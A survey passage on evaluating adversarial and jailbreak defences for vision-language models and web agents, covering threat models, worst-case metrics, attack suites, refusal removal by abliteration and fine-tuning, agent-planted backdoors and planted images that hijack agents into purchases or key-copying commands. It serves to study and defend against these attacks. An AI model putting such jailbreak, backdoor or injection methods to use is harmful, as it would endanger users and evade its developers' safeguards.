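Security researchers call the conditions of an attack a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe it in terms of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, either no experiment can contradict a claim of robustness or almost any experiment can. A complete claim about a VLM with a detector might read as follows (the figures are invented):

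> An attacker who has the weights and knows how the detector works optimises one image for 2,000 steps from each of five starting points, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. The best image gets past the detector and gets a harmful answer to 12% of 200 unseen requests, with one try per request, compared with 2% for the unaltered image. Two people judge the answers. The detector blocks 1% of ordinary inputs.

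"White-box" often means only that the attacker knows the model, and the attacker may still not know the defence. Xu and colleagues test PDA, a defence that rewords the user's question, under white-box access, which they define as access to the model's architecture and parameters. Their overview diagram shows an attack that uses the question's original wording. The attacks take the rewording into account only in the paper's separate adaptive tests.

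A defender may keep some information secret, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask that it be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions. A fixed vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction, and neither does anything stored in published weights.

A report should also define the attacker's goal precisely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which studies pop-ups planted on web pages, counts an attack on a defence that raises alarms as successful only if the agent takes the attacker's action before the first alarm. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problems researchers study in language models are less clearly defined than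 older ones. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so researchers should also report how often their judge is wrong.

An attack that exceeds the budget stated in a robustness claim doesn't refute that claim. DiffBreak, for instance, showed that DiffPure's usefulness is limited, but it didn't show that DiffPure's original claim was wrong.

Researchers differ on how much the attacker's computation matters. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on it because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to get past their safeguards, even though attackers still consistently succeed. A single success rate would not show that progress. The added effort matters for an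 online service, which can limit queries, but much less for a model whose weights are public. Plotting success rate against computing time would show both whether attacks succeed and how much computation they need.

A robustness claim should include how much the defence degrades the system for ordinary users, because a system that refuses everything is perfectly robust. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter from Protect AI on an agent built with GPT-4o-mini. With the filter, fixed prompt injections succeeded only 8.2% of the time, but the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell from 46.7% to 1.7%.

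Researchers should also name the model version, because a result for one release may not hold for the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness both rose and fell between versions, and that the changes varied by category of harm.

### Worst-case success and the average over attacks

Suppose researchers run a set A of attacks on n test cases. Let c(i, a) be 1 if the model still answers case i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy counts a case only if the model withstands every attack:

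robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over a in A of c(i, a)

For jailbreaks, let s(i, a) be 1 if attack a draws a harmful answer to request i. The worst-case success rate is then

worst-case success = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over a in A of s(i, a)

Here is an example with ten requests and three attacks:

| Attack | Requests it breaks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |
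| C | 6, 7 | 20% |
| Average of the three | | 30% |
| At least one of the three | 1 to 7 | 70% |

An attacker who can run all three attacks breaks seven of the ten requests, so 70% is the relevant figure. Adding a fourth attack that never works would lower the average to 22.5% without making the model any safer. The 9.8% that Zou, Phan and colleagues reported for circuit breakers on Mistral-7B is also an average, taken over nine attacks and a test with no attack. The share of requests that at least one attack broke must be at least as high as the strongest attack's success rate.

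Universal images need a different calculation. If A, B and C are three universal images and the attacker can plant only one, the best available rate is 40%:

best universal success = max over a in A of (1/n) · Σᵢ s(i, a)

A user who jailbreaks a private copy of the model can switch images between requests and reach a 70% success rate. Researchers should say whether they are reporting this rate or the rate for a single image. They should also choose the best image on one set of requests and measure its success rate on another, because the best score from many attempts is partly due to luck.

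The difference between the best attack and all attacks together can be large. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) used three language models as attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best attacker alone.

Averaging over scenarios can be just as misleading. In the same benchmark, attacks succeeded in 25 of 315 trials against Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 of 315 against GPT-5.4, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in a larger test of whether the models could protect a secret, Claude failed 38 times out of 60 and GPT-5.4 failed 14 times.

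### Checks on the attack itself

A low success rate can come from a strong defence or a broken attack. Researchers can catch many broken attacks by checking for results that should hold whatever the defence:

| Expected result | Reason | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget doesn't lower success | Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255 | The search gets stuck |
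| More steps don't lower success | The attacker can keep the best image found so far | The attack returns its last image, not its best |
| Many small steps do at least as well as one large step | The attacker can correct the direction at each step | Masked gradients |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box ones | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack | Masked gradients |
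| Gradient attacks beat random noise | Noise ignores what the model responds to | Masked gradients or a faulty loss |
| The attack works on the undefended model | No defence is there to stop it | An error in the attack's code |
| An attack with no budget almost always succeeds | The attacker can replace the whole picture | A weak search or a faulty loss |

An attack's success rate can level off and then rise again as steps are added, so choosing the number of steps takes particular care. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest doubling the number and checking that success doesn't increase. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini advises at least 1,000 steps. An evaluation with 10 or 100 steps can be correct, but it takes much more thought. One-step attacks are especially unreliable, because a network can learn gradients that point the wrong way near each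 image and still be just as vulnerable further out.

Researchers should compare attacks image by image as well as on average, because averages can hide a gradient attack's failures. For example, a gradient attack might break 60 images out of 100 and a black-box attack only 40. If the gradient attack failed on 25 of those 40, its gradients are probably misleading on part of the test set. For random-noise attacks, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 samples per image.

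Removing the limit on how much an image can change is a less decisive check for jailbreaks than for attacks on classifiers. Without a limit, an attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, so any sensible classifier will change its label. There is no similar guarantee that some image will make a VLM write harmful text. When Rando, Korevaar and colleagues attacked a Chameleon model defended with circuit breakers and put no limit on the image, their best universal image still succeeded on only 10% of requests. The defence may have been strong, or the loss may have been wrong for it. Schwinn and Geisler make a similar reservation about text embeddings. From work in other areas, they would expect success in every case, but this might not hold for refusals. A low success rate without a limit is therefore a reason to examine the attack more closely, but it doesn't prove that the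 attack is broken.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, while some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, do not pass them all.

### Repeated tries

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 30% and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Even rare successes add up:

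| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

However, an average success rate of 30% over many requests doesn't imply 97% after ten tries. If every request has a 30% chance of succeeding on each try, 97% of them will succeed at least once in ten tries. If three requests in ten always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 30% however often the attacker tries. Real systems lie somewhere in between, so researchers have to measure the rate after several tries rather than calculate it from the average.

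In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested defences against text jailbreaks. They ran a fixed set of 300 harmful requests once each, then let another language model make up to ten attempts at each request. The attacker had access to the model's replies but not its weights. The self-reminder defence adds a note after the user's message that repeats the model's safety obligations. Spotlighting marks the user's message as data, and the layered defence combines both with a check on the answer.

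| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: fixed | Ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B: fixed | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

If tries were independent, ten of them would give at least one success 98% of the time at a 34.0% success rate per try, and 64% of the time at 9.7%. The measured rates on Qwen were lower, at 74.3% and 45.0%, which would be expected if some requests are much harder than others. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good in the fixed test, but a difference appeared when the attacker could try again.

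Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra tries rather than from learning from the replies. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the replies succeeded on 70 with no defence and 41 with the layered defence, compared with 72 and 48 for an attacker who saw them.

The reported success rate should reflect how many answers the attacker can get. A user with a private copy of the model can generate answers until one is useful, so the relevant rate is the one after many tries. Someone who plants an image can also test thousands of versions on a private copy, but the victim's model may process the chosen image only once. Those private tests count as computation, and the success rate should be for a single answer from the victim's model. Researchers who count the best of many answers also need a stricter judge, because each extra answer is another chance for the judge to mark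 a failed attack as a success.

### Attack suites and benchmarks

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack for image classifiers in 2020. It runs two versions of APGD with different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a black-box random search. It needs no tuning, so defenders can't accidentally choose weak settings. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models in their paper, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still uses it as a standard test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) lists AutoAttack's settings as 100 iterations and five restarts.

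RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because AutoAttack can overestimate their robustness. This rules out purifiers that add random noise, such as DiffPure. Lee and Kim found that PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy more than AutoAttack did, which supports the exclusion.

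For language models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) names HarmBench and JailbreakBench as efforts to standardise jailbreak tests. HarmBench supplies harmful requests and a classifier for judging the answers. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, spread evenly over ten categories. Such collections go out of date as models improve. Bayoumi and colleagues set JailbreakBench aside because their undefended models complied with only 2.2% of its requests, so a defence could improve very little on that.

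No attack suite is as widely accepted for VLMs as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. AutoAttack's losses compare scores for a fixed set of labels, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. For attacks that cause wrong captions and answers, the nearest equivalent is the two-round attack that Schlarmann and colleagues ran on LLaVA. For jailbreaks, researchers can take harmful requests with pictures from HarmBench or MM-SafetyBench, but they still have to choose the target answers, number of steps and starting image.

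Even a very good suite of attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do, because the worst case it finds can't exceed the worst case over all allowed images. Adding an attack can never lower the measured worst case. Its designers also can't write a loss for a detector that doesn't exist yet. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven text defences for Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

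### What recent defence papers report

Several recent VLM defence papers do include white-box attacks on images, but they vary in how well the attack fits the defence:

| Defence | Gradient attack on the image | How the attack accounts for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| VLMShield | Yes | A second loss term rewards evading the detector |
| PDA | Yes | It averages over rewordings of the question |
| FlowGuard | Yes | A second term makes the input's statistics look ordinary |
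| Adversarially trained LLaVA (Wang, Xie and colleagues) | Yes | It attacks the retrained weights directly |
| Rank-based detector (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) | No, only ready-made images | Only the tests on text are adaptive |

These five papers suggest that checking whether a paper contains an adaptive attack is no longer enough, though they were hand-picked and can't show how common good practice is. *VLMShield* covers both inputs, with an image test built on HADES, an existing gradient attack, and a separate adaptive test for text. The PDA and FlowGuard papers leave out figures that readers need to judge how strong their attacks were.

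Usually only the developer of a closed model can run a white-box test on it. Outside testers normally work through the product. In such testing, automated attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded up to 11% of the time, depending on the family of attack. A low rate in this kind of test doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the weights. Developers who publish safety results should therefore state what access the testers had, and whether the testers optimised images or only used ready-made ones.

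### Who runs adaptive tests and what they cost

The designers of a defence usually test it first, though they have an interest in the result. Independent testers have often found it to be much weaker than the designers reported. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their evaluations by reading the paper on the defence to find reasons the defence might fail. They then built a loss that gradient descent could lower, chose a method for lowering it, and revised both after each attempt.

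Carlini, Athalye and colleagues report that re-implementing the nine defences in the 2018 study took five times as long as attacking them. They therefore ask designers to release their code and the exact trained model. The attacks can require only modest computing power. Bayoumi and colleagues ran eight full sets of attacks in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, or about four minutes per request, although white-box attacks on large VLMs need far more memory.

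AI agents may make such tests routine. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to write an attack. The agent succeeds if its attack halves the model's accuracy within the budget.

The agent that did best on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22, but made a one-step attack work on only 13. Where the gradients were masked, it never found the right fix. It also couldn't break any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mainly because it kept calling functions that version lacked. The models tested cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

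By July 2025, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and several agents combined broke 37%. They broke 87% of the simplified defences. These agents are well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

In *Claudini*, a more recent paper, AI agents wrote new white-box text attacks. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best existing attack worked on 47.5% of 40 unseen requests and the best new one on 80%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, success rose from 82% to 100%, even though the agents had developed that attack on other models. *Claudini* argues that every defence should be tested at least this way.

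That would be a sensible minimum for VLM defences too, but an agent's failure to break a defence is only weak evidence that the defence is robust. The *Claudini* agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, and did far worse when they started with only GCG. If breaking a defence takes a new idea, a person might manage it even though an agent failed.

### What a failed attack can show

A successful attack within the stated limits refutes the robustness claim, but it doesn't show that the idea behind the defence is useless. Tramèr and colleagues stress that some of the techniques they defeated might still help in another form.

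How strongly a failed attack supports a claim of robustness depends on how likely the attack was to succeed against a weak defence. A larger test set can't make up for a poor attack. If an attack fails on 1,000 randomly chosen requests, its true success rate on similar requests is probably below 0.3%, but a different attack could succeed on all of them.

Random testing is weaker still. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attacker who follows the gradient might find it in minutes. Only a certificate rules out every attack, and it does so only for the inputs and radius it covers. Adversarial training comes with no such proof. Researchers trust it because capable people have tried to break it and mostly failed.

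## What can be protected when the attacker holds the weights

A user who wants harmful answers from a model on their own computer can train it further until it stops refusing, or edit its weights directly, instead of crafting an adversarial image. Either change is permanent and affects every request, with or without an image. On Chameleon, subtracting the refusal direction worked more often than Rando and colleagues' best universal image. If refusals are this easy to remove, it is unclear whom a defence against adversarial images would protect.

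### What it costs to remove refusals

Very little training can undo a model's refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate against a small text model above 70% on three benchmarks. In the same experiments, circuit breakers reduced the damage considerably but did not restore reliable refusals.

Abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of a model's weights, needs no training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that it takes less computation than fine-tuning and does less harm to the model's ordinary answers. Free software now automates the edit, sometimes in a few minutes, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

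CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, reports that the altered models had almost no guardrails in one pilot test. But it also notes that the edit is less certain to work on the largest models and often makes them perform worse.

Most of these figures come from text models. A VLM's refusals come largely from its language model, so the same methods presumably work on VLMs too. Gulati and Raval (2026) tested this more directly in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small open VLM, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model scored its answers from 0 (harmless) to 100.

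On questions about ordinary photographs, the average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7. On questions without a picture it reached only 41.2, so a text-only safety test would have missed much of the damage. These averages use the worst of three answers to each question. When harmful examples made up only a tenth of the training data, the score on photographs was 39.1. The paper gives the same figure for a different experiment, so one of the two may be a mistake. The scores measure hostile or prejudiced answers, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would help with a crime.

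### Training models to resist tampering

Some developers try to make safeguards hard to remove. TAR, which resembles adversarial training, simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model at each training step, then adjusts the original so that the attacked copy would still refuse. SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers points against the gradient for ordinary ones, so that fine-tuning it to give better harmful answers makes its ordinary answers worse.

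Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, skipped fine-tuning and edited out the refusal direction instead. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to three sets of requests, before and after the edit:

| Safeguard | BeaverTails: before | After | AdvBench: before | After | HarmBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
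| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% | 7% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 93% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% | 29% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection. TAR did better, but the paper gives two attack success rates against it on HarmBench after the edit, 33% and 77%, so its advantage there is uncertain. The attack tried 96 edits and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. This overstates the success rate for a single edited copy, though against SEAM, ten edits chosen using other requests worked nearly as well as all 96.

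As with image defences, TAR and SEAM prepare the model for one kind of attack, and the attacker switches to another. Kuo and colleagues point out that both methods leave the harmful knowledge in the model and only make it harder to reach. They propose adding the edit to the training process, which lowered the success of their own attacks by 10% to 20%.

In a broader test, *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open language models, some with added defences. The researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) identifies only two published methods, including TAR, that gave public models some resistance to harmful fine-tuning, and reports that newer methods also fail against it.

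*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The paper identifies only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported pre-release tests of harmful fine-tuning.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more promising approach, because an attacker can't extract knowledge the model never had. Michigan Public reports that early research on biological weapons suggests this approach reduces harmful answers. It can't stop the model from fulfilling requests that need only general skill, such as writing abuse or a convincing scam.

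### Backdoors planted by AI agents

Attackers can also edit a model's weights to harm other people. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents planted backdoors in five small open VLMs. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, in this case a faint pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 4 levels. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edited the weights directly, without training or gradients, and changed at most 0.023% of them. No run cost more than $30, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run.

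Three of the five models screen images for unsafe content. The trigger made the altered versions pass 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The other two models answer questions about documents, and the trigger made their altered versions give the attacker's chosen string 78% to 100% of the time. Performance on ordinary images barely changed, so a user who checked only benchmark scores would not notice the alteration.

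The victims are people who use the altered copy. Someone who downloads the weights from the original developer can detect any edit made after release by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the published one. This check would not detect an edit made by an insider before release. Storing the weights at lower precision, a common remedy for backdoors, usually either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

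Dabholkar and colleagues also asked an AI agent to inspect the weights, without running the model or seeing a clean copy. It flagged every altered model and none of the clean ones. However, the attacking agents were told only to make the trigger work and preserve ordinary performance, not to hide the edits from an inspector. An attacker who knew about the inspection might get past it.

### Who a defence can still protect

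A defence built into the weights cannot stop someone who can change them. Anyone with their own copy of the model can remove a robust encoder as easily as they can remove its refusal behaviour. Defences can still help when the attacker has the weights but is attacking a copy that somebody else runs.

When a company offers an open model as a service, an attacker can compute gradients on a private copy but can't alter the company's copy. An attacker who wants harmful text can get it from the private copy. The attacker needs the company's copy only for something that only that copy can provide, such as access to customer records or approval to post a banned picture on a website.

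In the other case, an attacker plants an image that a user's own copy of the model processes. The user wants the defence to work, so they have no reason to remove it. They may not see the image themselves, because the model often processes it while working as an agent, which means it can take actions such as clicking links or typing commands.

### Planted images and web agents

Many web agents send the model a screenshot and a list of clickable items, then carry out the model's written choice. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a single picture on the page, such as a product photo, so that the agent would choose the attacker's item.

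Their attacker has the model's weights and the agent's code in advance. During the attack, the attacker controls only that one picture and doesn't know what the user will ask, where on the page the picture will appear or what will be next to it. The perturbation therefore has to be universal in several ways at once. If k is the picture's position and z the set of neighbouring pictures, the attack solves

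minimise over δ:  E_{k,z} [ J(page(v + δ, k, z); q_k, a_k) ],  with every |δⱼ| ≤ 16/255

Here q_k contains the user's request and the list of clickable items, and a_k is the answer that selects the attacker's item in that layout. The loss covers only the words that the agent's software turns into a click, because the software discards the rest.

Agents in four set-ups clicked the attacker's item in an average of 91.9% of cases, although they had chosen a different item on the unaltered page. In full runs with one of the agents, 86.9% ended with the attacker's item bought, booked or hired. Han and colleagues tested with new user requests, but both averages are for page layouts they had also used to optimise the attack. The six models they attacked are old by 2026 standards. Three existing defences had limited effect, and defences tailored to the attack helped only when they also made the agent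 much worse at ordinary tasks.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to cause more serious harm. They placed an optimised 700-by-500-pixel patch on web pages they controlled and tried to make agents run commands that copied private keys, deleted files or stopped services. They optimised each patch on the same open model it would attack. In 600 trials, the model wrote the target command 84.5% of the time, the agent's software accepted it as an action 47.0% of the time, and the intended damage followed 20.3% of the time. The last figure ranged from 0% to 55.8% across the five models.

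A low rate of damage here is weak evidence that an agent is safe. A patch succeeded in 11 of 12 trials in the position the team had trained it for, but failed in all 96 trials when they moved it elsewhere. Unlike the attack by Han and colleagues, this one did not average over positions, so a better attack might do much more damage.

An earlier benchmark, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), contains 200 tasks in which an attacker controls an image or a piece of text on the page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded 67% of the time while changing less than 5% of the page's pixels. The survey also reports that letting the agent reflect or explore several plans sometimes made the attack more successful. When Han and colleagues adapted the attack to their own agents and counted only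 completed clicks, it worked 9% to 16% of the time, so the success rate depends heavily on the agent and on what counts as success.

Attackers may not need gradients to get past defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* put malicious instructions into 360 web pages and repeatedly reworded the instructions according to how the defence responded. The attacks got past 21 defence set-ups about 92% of the time on average.

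| Study | Access in advance | Control during the attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Weights and agent code | One picture, up to 16/255 | 91.9% (attacker's item clicked) |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Weights | One patch in a fixed place | 20.3% (damage done) |
| *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* | Weights, or other models for transfer | One image or piece of text | 67% |
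| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | Knowledge of the defence and its responses | Instructions in the page | About 92% |

### Should tests assume full access?

People who want defences tested against attackers with full access cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the enemy knows the system. The weights of many models are already public, and secret ones can leak. In March 2023, for instance, somebody leaked Meta's first LLaMA model, which was meant only for approved researchers.

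Critics reply that this standard has little to do with real attacks, and that by working on robustness at 8/255, researchers have spent years on the wrong problem. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers rarely name a realistic situation in which an attacker must keep a change too small to see. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Apruzzese and colleagues made a related complaint in their 2022 paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients".

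Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues accept that stickers and other crude tricks have often achieved the same result as invisible perturbations, and that critics could reasonably ask "so what?". They argue that VLMs change this, because people now ask a chatbot whether a photograph is real or which product to buy. The user sees an ordinary picture and has no sign that the model is responding to something else, so the harm depends on the change being hard to see.

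Recent evidence also supports the critics. Reworded instructions got past web agents' defences without gradients, as did the text attacker of Bayoumi and colleagues, who had ten tries. The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* computed no gradients either, even though they had access to every weight. The survey by Jain and colleagues counts researchers' assumptions, so it can't show how often criminals use gradient attacks.

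Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that only one person needs the skill to compute the gradients, since anyone can then copy the finished image. The argument that attackers lack the expertise is also getting weaker because AI agents can now write white-box attacks, as the agents in *Claudini* did for text.

Much of this dispute comes from confusing assumptions about what the attacker knows with assumptions about how far the attacker may change an image. Kerckhoffs's principle covers only the attacker's knowledge, and the evidence supports it for any model with public weights. The critics' case is strongest on image changes, especially for agents. If nobody is watching the agent's screen, a large, obvious patch may work as well as a faint one. A sensible test would therefore still give the attacker full access to the model, but limit changes to the image according to who will see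 it. It would also include visible text, which an attacker can write without gradients.

### Secret weights and private changes

Keeping the weights secret stops outsiders from editing the model or computing gradients through it. As a defence, this assumes that nobody steals or leaks the weights, and that images optimised on other models don't work on this one. Images that jailbreak a model transfer to other models less reliably than images that make a model misread a picture. Secrecy is no longer an option once a developer has published the weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

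A company that uses an open model can instead retrain it privately, so that the attacker has only an approximate copy. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that this would hinder a careless attacker, but not one who retrains the public model in similar ways and optimises the attack against all the versions. The protection fails if the attacker obtains the changed weights or guesses roughly how the company made them. The company would then have to retrain the model again, which takes far longer than changing a password.

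*The Safety Gap Toolkit* warns that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when all the training data are harmless, so the company should retest the model's refusals after every private change.

### Limiting what an agent can do

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers of open models can't rely on safeguards outside the weights, because whoever downloads the model decides which safeguards to run with it. People who run an agent for their own use can rely on such safeguards, since the safeguards protect them.

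Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, gives the authority to act to ordinary program code. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it arrives on, regardless of its content. Anything that combines several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. A small program outside the model then chooses the task and allows or blocks each action, using only trusted inputs. Because there are only a few levels, Shkolnikov could check every case and prove that untrusted input can't change the task or authorise an action, even if it completely controls what the model writes.

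The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the operator, the labelling of inputs, the monitoring program or the part of the system that carries out actions. It doesn't cover the content of the answer, which untrusted text can still influence. Extra prompts that strip commands from such text worked 94% of the time on new test cases and 87% against an adaptive attacker.

Shkolnikov tested only text, but the proof doesn't depend on how the model interprets its input, so it should also hold for images that the system labels correctly. However, a web agent needs the untrusted page to do its job. A screenshot shows the attacker's picture next to everything else, so the whole screenshot would take the lowest trust level. A strict rule would then block every action that depended on the screenshot, including the click that the user wanted.

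A looser rule would let the user authorise a kind of action in advance, while the details could come from the page. If the user has asked for a lamp under $50, a planted image could not make the agent copy a private key. The rule would limit the loss to $50, but the image could still make the agent buy the attacker's lamp, as the images of Han and colleagues did.

Permissions also have to be specific. Every harmless task in *AgentHijack* required the agent to open a terminal, so a rule that simply allowed or forbade terminals would have either let the attack through or blocked the user's own work. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, separate checks on copying files and changing settings, fewer privileges for the agent, and an isolated environment in which mistakes do little damage.

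### Asking a person to confirm

They also suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions, but don't test this either. It assumes the user can tell a bad action from a good one. A command to copy a private key would look strange to anyone who understood it, but the attacker's lamp is a real product that fits the request, so most users would approve it.

The user also has to be asked before the agent acts. In some successful attacks in *AgentHijack*, the agent ran the malicious command and then finished its assigned task, so a user who checked only the finished work would have found nothing wrong.

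Too many confirmation questions would also make the check useless. If an agent asks before each of 50 actions a day and meets one planted image a month, the user sees about 1,500 harmless questions for each one that matters, and will probably stop reading them. Confirmation is more likely to work if the agent asks only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions. The program that carries out the action should generate the question's wording, because a model that has misread the page may also describe its action wrongly.
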